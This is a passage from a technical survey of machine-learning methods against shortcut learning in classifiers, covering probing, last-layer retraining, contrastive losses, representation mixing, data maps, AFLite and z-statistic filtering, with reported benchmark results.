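The pipeline assumes that a short rule can describe the shortcut, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. It does not assume that whatever a weak model learns is a shortcut. It relies on language models to identify what belongs to the task, because each edit must remove the pattern and preserve the label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label.

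A test on two sets of film reviews, which a model classifies as positive or negative, suggests that this check is useful. The statistical stage selected sentiment words, which are part of the task, but the edits had no significant effect for any of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test. This is probably because an edit that keeps the sentiment leaves the classifier other evidence for it.

However, better descriptions do not help every remedy. With the product of experts, the patterns from *UNMASK* gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% on CivilComments, while ten words chosen by a simple correlation score gave 69.3%. Automatic naming can replace the assumption behind weak models with one that researchers can inspect and test when the shortcut is in text and a rule can express it. This pipeline cannot do the same for other shortcuts, including those in images.

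## Contrastive learning and other changes to the representation

In a classifier such as BERT, an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer computes the class scores from them. Ensembles, reweighting and confidence regularisation act through the loss on the final prediction. A model can lower that loss by making its final layer rely less on the shortcut, even if the encoder still represents it. Other methods try to change the representation itself.

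### Probing debiased models

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether robust models still encode the shortcut. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a frozen model's representations. Here the property was a known shortcut, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Half of the sentence pairs had the property, so guessing would score 50%.

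They also measured how easily the probe learns, using a compression score:

C = L_uniform / L_online

L_uniform is the number of bits needed to record all the answers without a probe, which is one bit per pair for a yes-or-no property. L_online is the number needed with a probe. The probe trains on a growing part of the data and predicts the next part at each stage. An answer takes few bits to record when the probe predicts it confidently and correctly, so a higher score means that the property is easier to extract.

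The table shows results for word overlap in BERT-base models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation, small-sample biased model | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
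| Debiased focal loss, very small BERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

On MNLI, every remedy made overlap easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. Compression, the measure of extractability, also rose as Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by increasing its exponent γ from 1 to 4. Comparisons across remedies are weaker evidence. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, but each covered only six to eight models, too few for any of the correlations to be statistically significant alone. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of debiased focal loss improved robustness but made overlap harder to extract.

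The main result may occur because a model has to detect overlap to correct for it. Over-corrected models avoid predicting entailment when overlap is high, which requires them to represent overlap in some way.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the representation, but not that the model's own final layer uses it. An unsuccessful linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a more complex classifier might still recover it. Probes can also memorise their training data, which is one reason to report compression along with accuracy and to include a network with random weights as a baseline.

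Encoding a shortcut feature is not necessarily a fault, either. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that information about negation may help a model generalise. Their negation probe predicts only whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, so it can't distinguish a model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction from one that represents what "never" negates.

### Retraining only the last layer

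Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can become much more robust with no change to its representation. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a new final layer, by logistic regression, on a small held-out set in which every group is the same size.

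They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. An ℓ1 penalty sets many of the new layer's weights to exactly zero, so the layer can ignore irrelevant features.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text.

| Dataset | Ordinary | DFR | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
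| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO on three of the four datasets and needs group labels only for the held-out set. It doesn't change the encoder, so a probe for the background would give the same result before and after, even though worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises by 18 points.

To see what the encoder had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues pasted the birds onto plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds-style images scored 73.8% on the worst group of the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Removing every conflicting example from the training set changed these scores to 38.4% and 94.0%. Training on grey images from the start gave 95.5%, so the shortcut barely reduced what the encoder learned about birds.

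*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to compare the encoders that different remedies produce. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO beat ordinary training by 90.6% to 68.8%. With both final layers retrained, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 90.0%. No remedy kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. The gains from GroupDRO and reweighting therefore came mostly from a better final layer. The comparison did not include contrastive methods.

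Pretraining explains part of the Waterbirds result. A ResNet-50 whose encoder was trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new final layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of whether a remedy improves features. On the other datasets, training the encoder on the task helped more.

Last-layer retraining cannot supply features that the encoder lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recognise the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When it matched in every image, the encoder had not learned the vehicle well enough for retraining to work. Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on a preference the network has already learned. When shape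 and texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of images by shape and the rest by texture. A new last layer trained on images without their usual texture raised the share classified by shape to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

Two methods change which features reach the final layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024) criticises reweighting and contrastive losses as indirect, and tries to identify causal features and filter out spurious ones.

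*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also removes DFR's need for group labels. It uses several other pretrained encoders to find examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. It then rescales the original network's features to shrink the difference between these outliers and the rest of the class, and keeps the outliers that move back to their labelled class. Finally, it trains a new final layer on equal numbers of these outliers and typical examples. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 75.3% on MNLI and 89.1% on CelebA, where using only the original network's features gave 84.3%. The method still depends on an encoder that has learned the task's features.

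### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains the encoder by comparing examples. For each example, called the anchor, the researcher chooses positives, whose representations should be close to the anchor's, and negatives, whose representations should be far from it. The loss for one anchor is

L_con = −(1/M) Σ_m log [ exp(z·z_m⁺/τ) / (Σ_j exp(z·z_j⁺/τ) + Σ_n exp(z·z_n⁻/τ)) ]

- z is the anchor's representation.
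- z_m⁺ is the representation of the m-th of M positives. The index j also runs over the positives.
- z_n⁻ is the representation of the n-th of N negatives.
- z·z′ is the dot product. All representations have length 1, so it measures similarity, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
- τ, the temperature, is a positive constant. A smaller value makes the most similar negatives matter more.

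The loss falls as the anchor becomes more similar to its positives and less similar to its negatives. In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, the positives are examples with the anchor's label and the negatives are examples with other labels. The model can still lower the loss by using the shortcut, because most positives share the anchor's shortcut value and most negatives do not.

### Correct-N-Contrast

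Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, choose pairs that the shortcut cannot explain. The method has three steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, with strong regularisation or early stopping, and record its prediction for every training example.
2. For each anchor, choose positives with the same label but a different prediction, and negatives with a different label but the same prediction.
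3. Train a second model on λL_con + (1 − λ)L_cross, where L_cross is the usual cross-entropy and λ sets the balance.

The predictions stand in for the unknown shortcut. On Waterbirds, the first model's outputs identified the background with 94.7% accuracy.

In this hypothetical batch of four images, the second model's representations still mostly reflect the background. The last column gives each image's similarity to image A, the anchor.

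| Image | Label | First model's prediction | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird | – |
| B: waterbird on land | waterbird | landbird | 0.2 |
| C: landbird on land | landbird | landbird | 0.1 |
| D: landbird on water | landbird | waterbird | 0.8 |

B is the positive and D is the negative. C plays no part, because its label and its prediction both differ from A's. With τ = 0.5, the loss is

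−log [ e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1.6) ] ≈ 1.46

Training moves A towards B and away from D. If the two similarities swapped, the loss would fall to 0.26. The encoder can't reach that loss by using the background, which A shares with D but not with B, so it has to use the bird.

Ordinary supervised contrastive learning would more often pair A with another waterbird on water, at a similarity of perhaps 0.9, and contrast A with C. The loss on that comparison is already only 0.18, so training on it would change the encoder little. Consistent with this, supervised contrastive learning scored 62.3% on the worst Waterbirds group in experiments, about the same as ordinary training.

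The next table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. In the digit images, a colour matches the label 99.5% of the time. The model was ResNet-50 for the photographs and BERT for the comments.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
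| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| GroupDRO | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

Correct-N-Contrast comes close to GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy without group labels for the training examples. But on CivilComments it does no better than Just Train Twice on the worst group, and its average accuracy is nine points lower. DFR scored higher on Waterbirds (92.9%) and about the same on CelebA (88.3%), although it trains on held-out examples with group labels. Contrastive training is also slow. When Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI, Correct-N-Contrast took 39 hours and ordinary training took 4.

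Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about alignment, the average distance between representations of examples that share a class but not a shortcut value. For each class y, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_worst(y) − L_average(y) ≤ B·C₁·L_align(y) + max_g C₂ √(8 log(|G_y|/δ) / n_g)

Here L_worst and L_average are the class's worst-group and average losses, and L_align is the largest alignment distance between any two groups in the class. B limits the size of the final layer's weights, C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. |G_y| is the number of groups in the class, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. If two groups had identical representations, the final layer would have to produce the same outputs for both.

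The second term is large for small groups. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so with δ = 0.05 the term is 0.73 times the largest possible loss, and the theorem guarantees very little. In the experiments, alignment still predicted fairly well which pairing rule works best. Of the four rules compared, the full Correct-N-Contrast rule had the smallest alignment distance and the highest worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Alignment misordered only the two middle rules. On Waterbirds, choosing negatives only by prediction gave a larger distance than choosing them only by label, but higher worst-group accuracy (86.1% against 82.2%). An estimate of how much the representation reveals about the background ranked all four rules correctly on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

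### Contrast with a biased model's features

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to language tasks. Its biased model is a very small BERT, and the method uses both that model's predictions and its representations.

- Positives come from examples for which the biased model gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. These probably contain a shortcut that points to the wrong answer. From those with the anchor's label, the method takes the 150 least similar to the anchor.
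- The main negative is the example with a different label that lies closest to the anchor in the biased model's representation. The method finds it again for each epoch, using the biased model's checkpoint from that epoch, because the shortcuts that a model encodes change during training. Other negatives come from a stored queue of recent representations.

The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.1 and cross-entropy has a weight of 0.9. The table shows results for BERT-base, and every remedy uses the same biased model.

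| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | Overlap compression on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 3.29 |
| Reweighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 61.6 | 3.68 |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | 67.3 | 82.2 | 62.2 | 3.68 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.2 | 64.9 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 4.34 |
| Feature-level contrast | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 63.3 | 2.79 |

The clearest benefit is that in-distribution accuracy does not fall. The one-point lead over the product of experts on HANS is about as large as the spread between runs. Lyu and colleagues report results for several thresholds and numbers of pairs, and the settings they use scored highest on HANS, so some of the lead may come from tuning.

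This is the only remedy in the table that made overlap harder to extract than ordinary training did, but a probe still detected overlap with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 88.8% after ordinary training. The pairing rules matter here too. HANS accuracy fell to about 66% with random positives or random negatives, and to 63.2% with both.

### Contrast with masked words

Another way to get pairs is to edit the anchor. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, mask one word at a time in order to teach a text classifier which words determine the label. In "This Spielberg film was wonderful", the word "wonderful" makes the review positive, while "Spielberg" may only happen to appear in many positive reviews. Their method has four steps:

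1. Rank the words by how strongly the loss responds to small changes in them, using an ordinarily trained classifier.
2. Take the highest-ranked word in a text and let a pretrained BERT suggest four replacements.
3. Classify the four edited texts. If the predictions are evenly split between the classes, treat the word as causal. Otherwise, try the next word.
4. Mask the causal word to make a negative, x⁻, and mask some other word to make a positive, x⁺.

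With one pair per text, the contrastive loss is

L_c = max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

where d is the distance between two representations. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least one unit farther from the original text than the positive is. Training adds this loss, with a weight, to the usual classification loss.

Choi and colleagues trained BERT-base on 1,700 film reviews and tested it on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.6%. On edited pairs for natural language inference, it rose only from 52.7% to 54.5%, a gain within the spread between runs.

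Later papers question whether replacing one word at a time is enough. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found that the measured effect of each word shrinks when a sentence contains several causal words. In "a wonderful, moving film", for example, replacing "wonderful" may not change the predicted sentiment, because "moving" still supports it. They instead estimate whether a word is necessary for the sentiment and whether it is sufficient. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) replaces words in groups and combines several negatives for each text.

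### Badly chosen pairs

A contrastive loss discourages the encoder from representing whatever distinguishes an anchor from its positives, even if it is not a shortcut. Suppose the first model in Correct-N-Contrast misclassifies a waterbird on water because only its head is visible. The method then pairs the image with correctly classified waterbirds, and the encoder learns to ignore differences in visible body parts, some of which may help to identify other birds. A mislabelled image does more direct harm, because the loss pulls its representation towards the wrong class.

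The experiments show that pair quality matters, though they don't isolate which features the encoder loses. Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours of their digits and replaced a share of them with random ones before choosing pairs. With 25% replaced, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%. The accuracy of Just Train Twice fell further under the same noise, from 78.4% to 43.6%. In C2L, skipping the test with four replacements lowered accuracy on the edited inference pairs to 50.4%, below the 52.7% of plain BERT. This difference is again close to the spread between runs, but it fits the concern that masking the wrong word can teach the model to rely on that word.

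### Mixing representations

InterpoLated Learning, which Korakakis and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the representation without negatives or a contrastive loss. A very small BERT first sorts the training set, treating the examples it classifies correctly as aligned and the rest as conflicting. During training, the method mixes each aligned example x_i with a random conflicting example x_j that has the same label:

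z_i = (1 − λ) f_enc(x_i) + λ f_enc(x_j)

Here f_enc is the main model's encoder, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, redrawn each time. The final layer receives z_i in place of the aligned example's own representation, and the label stays the same. Conflicting examples go through unchanged.

To see the intended effect in a simplified case, suppose one feature encodes the shortcut, with a value of 1 for the aligned example and −1 for the conflicting one, and another encodes the task, with a value of 1 for both. At the average λ of 0.25, the shortcut feature shrinks to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while the task feature stays at 1, so the final layer gets a weaker signal from the shortcut. Because λ never exceeds 0.5, mixing cannot make the shortcut feature negative. Letting λ range up to 1 would allow this, and it gave lower accuracy in the experiments, as did mixing examples from different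 classes.

The method takes about 5 hours on MNLI, compared with 4 for ordinary training. It does not depend much on the small BERT. When the main model identified the conflicting examples itself after two epochs, HANS accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 75.6% when the small BERT identified them. The small BERT found 95.1% of MNLI's conflicting examples, but this figure doesn't measure how many other examples, including mislabelled ones, it selected.

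Korakakis and colleagues probed BERT-base models trained on MNLI. The table gives compression scores for three shortcuts.

| Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| DFR | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

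They conclude that their method reduces shortcut features in the representation. However, the differences from ordinary training are within the spread between runs, and probe accuracy for overlap is almost the same (86.7% against 86.9%). The results support the weaker conclusion that the method avoids the increase seen with the product of experts and confidence regularisation. The scores for the product of experts need checking, because the paper prints exactly the same probing results for Just Train Twice.

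HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6% even though the shortcut was about as easy to extract as before. The improvement must therefore come mainly from how the model uses its features, or from better task features that these probes do not measure.

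## Filtering examples with data maps and adversarial filters

Ensembles, reweighting and contrastive losses change how the main model trains. Filtering removes training examples and the model then trains as usual, so the result depends on which examples are removed. Deleting every example that a biased model gets right can teach the main model the reverse of the shortcut, and deleting examples until all groups are the same size requires group labels. Data maps and adversarial filters don't need group labels or a description of the shortcut. They rank examples by how easily a model learns them, on the assumption that shortcuts make examples easy to learn.

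### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a model on the whole dataset for E epochs. After each epoch e, they record the probability p_e that the model gives to the correct label of each example. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

μ_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i)

σ_i = √[ (1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y_i | x_i) − μ_i)² ]

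The table works these out for three invented examples over five epochs.

| Example | Probability of the correct label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.958 | 0.032 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.215 |
| Hard | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.060 | 0.026 |

A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one. Easy examples lie at the top left, hard ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. The points form an arch, because a probability with mean μ cannot have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)). An example with very high or very low confidence therefore lies near the left edge.

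The formulas ignore the order of the epochs. An example that the model learns steadily, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, has a variability of 0.31, which is higher than that of the ambiguous example in the table. The ambiguous region therefore contains both examples that the model learns late and examples on which its predictions fluctuate.

### Training on the ambiguous third

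Swayamdipta and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different thirds of a dataset, starting from the same pretrained model each time. One dataset was WinoGrande, from *WinoGrande* (2019), which has 40,399 training sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one sentence, a man buys roses instead of carnations because the ____ "were more beautiful". The out-of-distribution test was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

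| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by AFLite, an adversarial filter | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Third with the lowest confidence (hard) | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave a score 1.6 points higher on WSC than training on the full dataset, but WSC has only 424 questions, so the gain is about seven questions. Training on a random third lowered the WSC score by only 0.4 points. The subsets differed more on the in-distribution test, where the score fell by 6.4 points with the random third and by only 1.0 with the ambiguous third.

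The next table gives results for three other datasets. The out-of-distribution test for SNLI and MNLI is NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,105 handmade pairs that test logic, word meaning and other skills. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its out-of-distribution test is a version of Adversarial SQuAD. The SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, and the QNLI figures are averages.

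| Training data | SNLI | Diagnostics | MNLI | Diagnostics | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third matched training on the full data in distribution and beat it by about two points on each out-of-distribution test. Of these tests, only Adversarial SQuAD targets a particular shortcut, matching words between question and passage. WSC and NLI Diagnostics measure general robustness, so gains on them don't prove that the model relies less on a shortcut.

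### Why a filter can't keep only difficult examples

Training on a small set of ambiguous examples can fail unless the set includes some easy ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues shrank the ambiguous subset of WinoGrande, training worked with 25% of the data or more, but with 17% or less the model performed at chance, even after several restarts. Training on random subsets kept working until they shrank to 1% of the data. Replacing a tenth of the 17% ambiguous subset with easy examples made training work again, and the model then had higher in-distribution accuracy than one trained on a random 17%. Replacing more of the subset lowered accuracy. Swayamdipta and colleagues leave finding the best mixture as an open problem.

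A different drawback of hard examples is that many are mislabelled. To show this, the researchers flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all from the easy region, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A linear classifier using only the confidence score separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test, while one using only variability reached an F1 of 70%.

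They then applied the confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%. In one SNLI pair labelled as entailment, the premise describes a group of men driving a blue car, while the hypothesis describes one woman driving it.

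This explains why the ambiguous third usually beat the hard third. An example that conflicts with the shortcut and an example with a wrong label can both have low confidence, so a filter that keeps the hardest examples keeps both kinds. The ambiguous region probably contains fewer wrong labels, because an example has low variability when the model assigns its wrong label a low probability throughout training.

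### AFLite

Adversarial filtering is slightly older than data maps. *WinoGrande* used an algorithm called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) to clean its own dataset, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied a theory and tested it on other data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, such as 10% of SNLI. Use it to compute a representation of every remaining example, and discard the part it trained on.
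2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the representations in the training part and predict the labels in the held-out part. Repeat this with m different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least τ.
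5. Return to step 2 with what is left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach τ or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size n.

For instance, with τ = 0.75, an example that the classifiers predict correctly in 18 of 20 held-out trials has a score of 0.9 and is a candidate for removal, while one they predict correctly in 12 of 20 stays. Le Bras and colleagues used m = 64, k = 10,000 and τ = 0.75 to make a strict version of SNLI. Shrinking the data to 92,000 examples takes about 40 rounds at 10,000 examples per round, but each round takes little compute because only linear classifiers need training.

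The theory starts from an ideal filter, which would find the subset S of at least n examples that minimises the classifiers' expected held-out accuracy:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} s_i

Here s_i is the expected predictability score of example i within S. Checking every subset is impossible, so AFLite removes the largest terms of the sum and recomputes the rest, because each removal changes what the classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered only once with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure, so the single pass left many more examples that were easy to predict.

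AFLite also differs from a data map because it never scores an example with a classifier trained on that example. A data map uses the model's predictions on its own training examples, and a large network that memorises a conflicting example will eventually give that example's label a high probability.

In a synthetic test, Le Bras and colleagues arranged two classes in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, and added a shortcut to 75% of the points. With the circles farthest apart, filtering with AFLite lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, close to chance. The accuracy of a non-linear classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter removed most of the shortcut and left the task learnable.

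The next table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on the non-entailed pairs in HANS after training on SNLI, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on the filtered data gave better results on all three heuristics than training on three times as much unfiltered data, although the gain on the third is close to the spread between runs (15.2 points). Le Bras and colleagues don't report scores for the entailed pairs, so those scores may have fallen, as they did with the product of experts. On most other tests, scores with the filtered and full datasets were within about a point and a half of each other. On NLI Diagnostics, accuracy with the filtered data was 0.9 points higher on logic and 2.7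 points lower on sentence structure.

Filtering worked less well on images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult to classify. Their strongest network scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the full dataset. They point out that language models start from pretrained representations, whereas these image networks had to learn everything from the remaining images.

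AFLite can also produce harder benchmarks when applied to the test set. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on SNLI to 62.6% on the filtered version. The accuracy of a model given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter had removed many of the known cues. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Mislabeled examples would also lower human accuracy, because classifiers rarely predict the wrong labels, so AFLite keeps those examples.

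### The z-statistic

A filter can also look for the correlations directly. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after a negation or as sarcasm. In a dataset that meets this standard, a word occurs equally often with every label, and a z-statistic measures how far it departs from that:

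z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

- n is the number of times the word occurs.
- p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label.
- p₀ is the share expected without a correlation, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels.

Suppose a word occurs 1,800 times in SNLI, 720 of them (40%) in entailed pairs. Then z = 0.0667/0.0111 = 6.0. If it occurred only 180 times with the same 40% share, z would be 1.9. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the threshold at about 5, so the word is a detectable artefact only at the higher count. Earlier studies ranked words by p̂ alone, which overlooks common words with a mild skew. The words with the highest z for the neutral label in SNLI were "for" and "to".

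Collecting more data in the same way does not help. In their simplified model of a two-label task, a person drafts examples at random and discards a fraction r of those in which a word appears with the label that seems unnatural for it. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the proportion with the other label approaches 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.2, this proportion settles at 0.556 however large the dataset grows, while z rises with the square root of n, the word's number of occurrences, from 1.1 at 100 occurrences to 11 at 10,000.

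Models learn these mild correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT-base, a small language model, SNLI inputs of a single word each. Words with high z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points on average, compared with words with low z. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this may not hold for full sentences.

Filtering with the statistic means removing examples in which a word occurs with the label it is skewed towards. In the first case above, removing 180 of the 720 entailed pairs leaves 540 entailed pairs out of 1,620, or a third. Later work combines such a filter with generated examples. Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to throw away a whole example because of one word. In SNLI, "nobody" nearly always occurs with the contradiction label, so balancing it by removal would remove nearly every example that contains it.

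They also applied the statistic to data maps. They took the ambiguous part of SNLI, balanced its labels, and compared it with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous part had far fewer words above the threshold, including among common words with a mild skew. This is more direct evidence than the results on WSC or NLI Diagnostics that selecting ambiguous examples removes shortcuts, at least single-word ones.

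### The auxiliary model behind a filter

Unlike the z-statistic, which requires a list of features but no trained model, data maps and AFLite need a trained model, just as the product of experts needs a biased one. The choice of model changes the result. Weaker networks than RoBERTa-large give less distinct regions on a data map, and the same example may fall in a different region depending on the model. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI filtered with representations from an older recurrent network, 71.4% with BERT's and 62.6% with its own. More examples are predictable with a stronger auxiliary model, whether it relies on a shortcut or on the meaning of the sentences.

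The two families also use similar information, which is why Sanh and colleagues could locate their weak model's confident errors on a data map. The product of experts learns little from examples that the biased model already predicts, and a filter has a similar effect by discarding easy examples once, before training begins. The filter therefore shares the biased model's main weakness, which is that neither can distinguish examples that are easy because of a shortcut from examples that are easy for other reasons.

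Filtering also saves less computation than the smaller dataset suggests, because drawing the map requires training a model on all the data first. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that stopping this training early gives similar scores. Anyone can then reuse the filtered dataset.

### The case against balancing

Filtering and augmentation are both meant to balance a dataset so that easy features no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can't remove every shortcut and would be harmful if it did.

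They first show that balancing single words is not enough. Take a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so all have a z of zero. A model can still memorise the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". It can only guess the label of "good" on its own. Balancing pairs of words too would fix this, but the same problem returns with longer phrases.

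Balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, leaves nothing to learn. For example, suppose a task has two binary inputs, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each input alone is uninformative, so the data are already balanced for single inputs. Balancing the pairs would mean adding every pair again with the opposite label, after which nothing predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts while preserving the task, and whether an algorithm could find it.

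Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. A model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would learn to make no such assumption. They agree, however, that a model should not fall back on social stereotypes in this way.

They also describe an arms race in which dataset makers filter out examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the filtered data within a year or two. On HellaSwag, an adversarially filtered test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They recommend adding text with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, letting models abstain when the context is insufficient, and fine-tuning on fewer examples.

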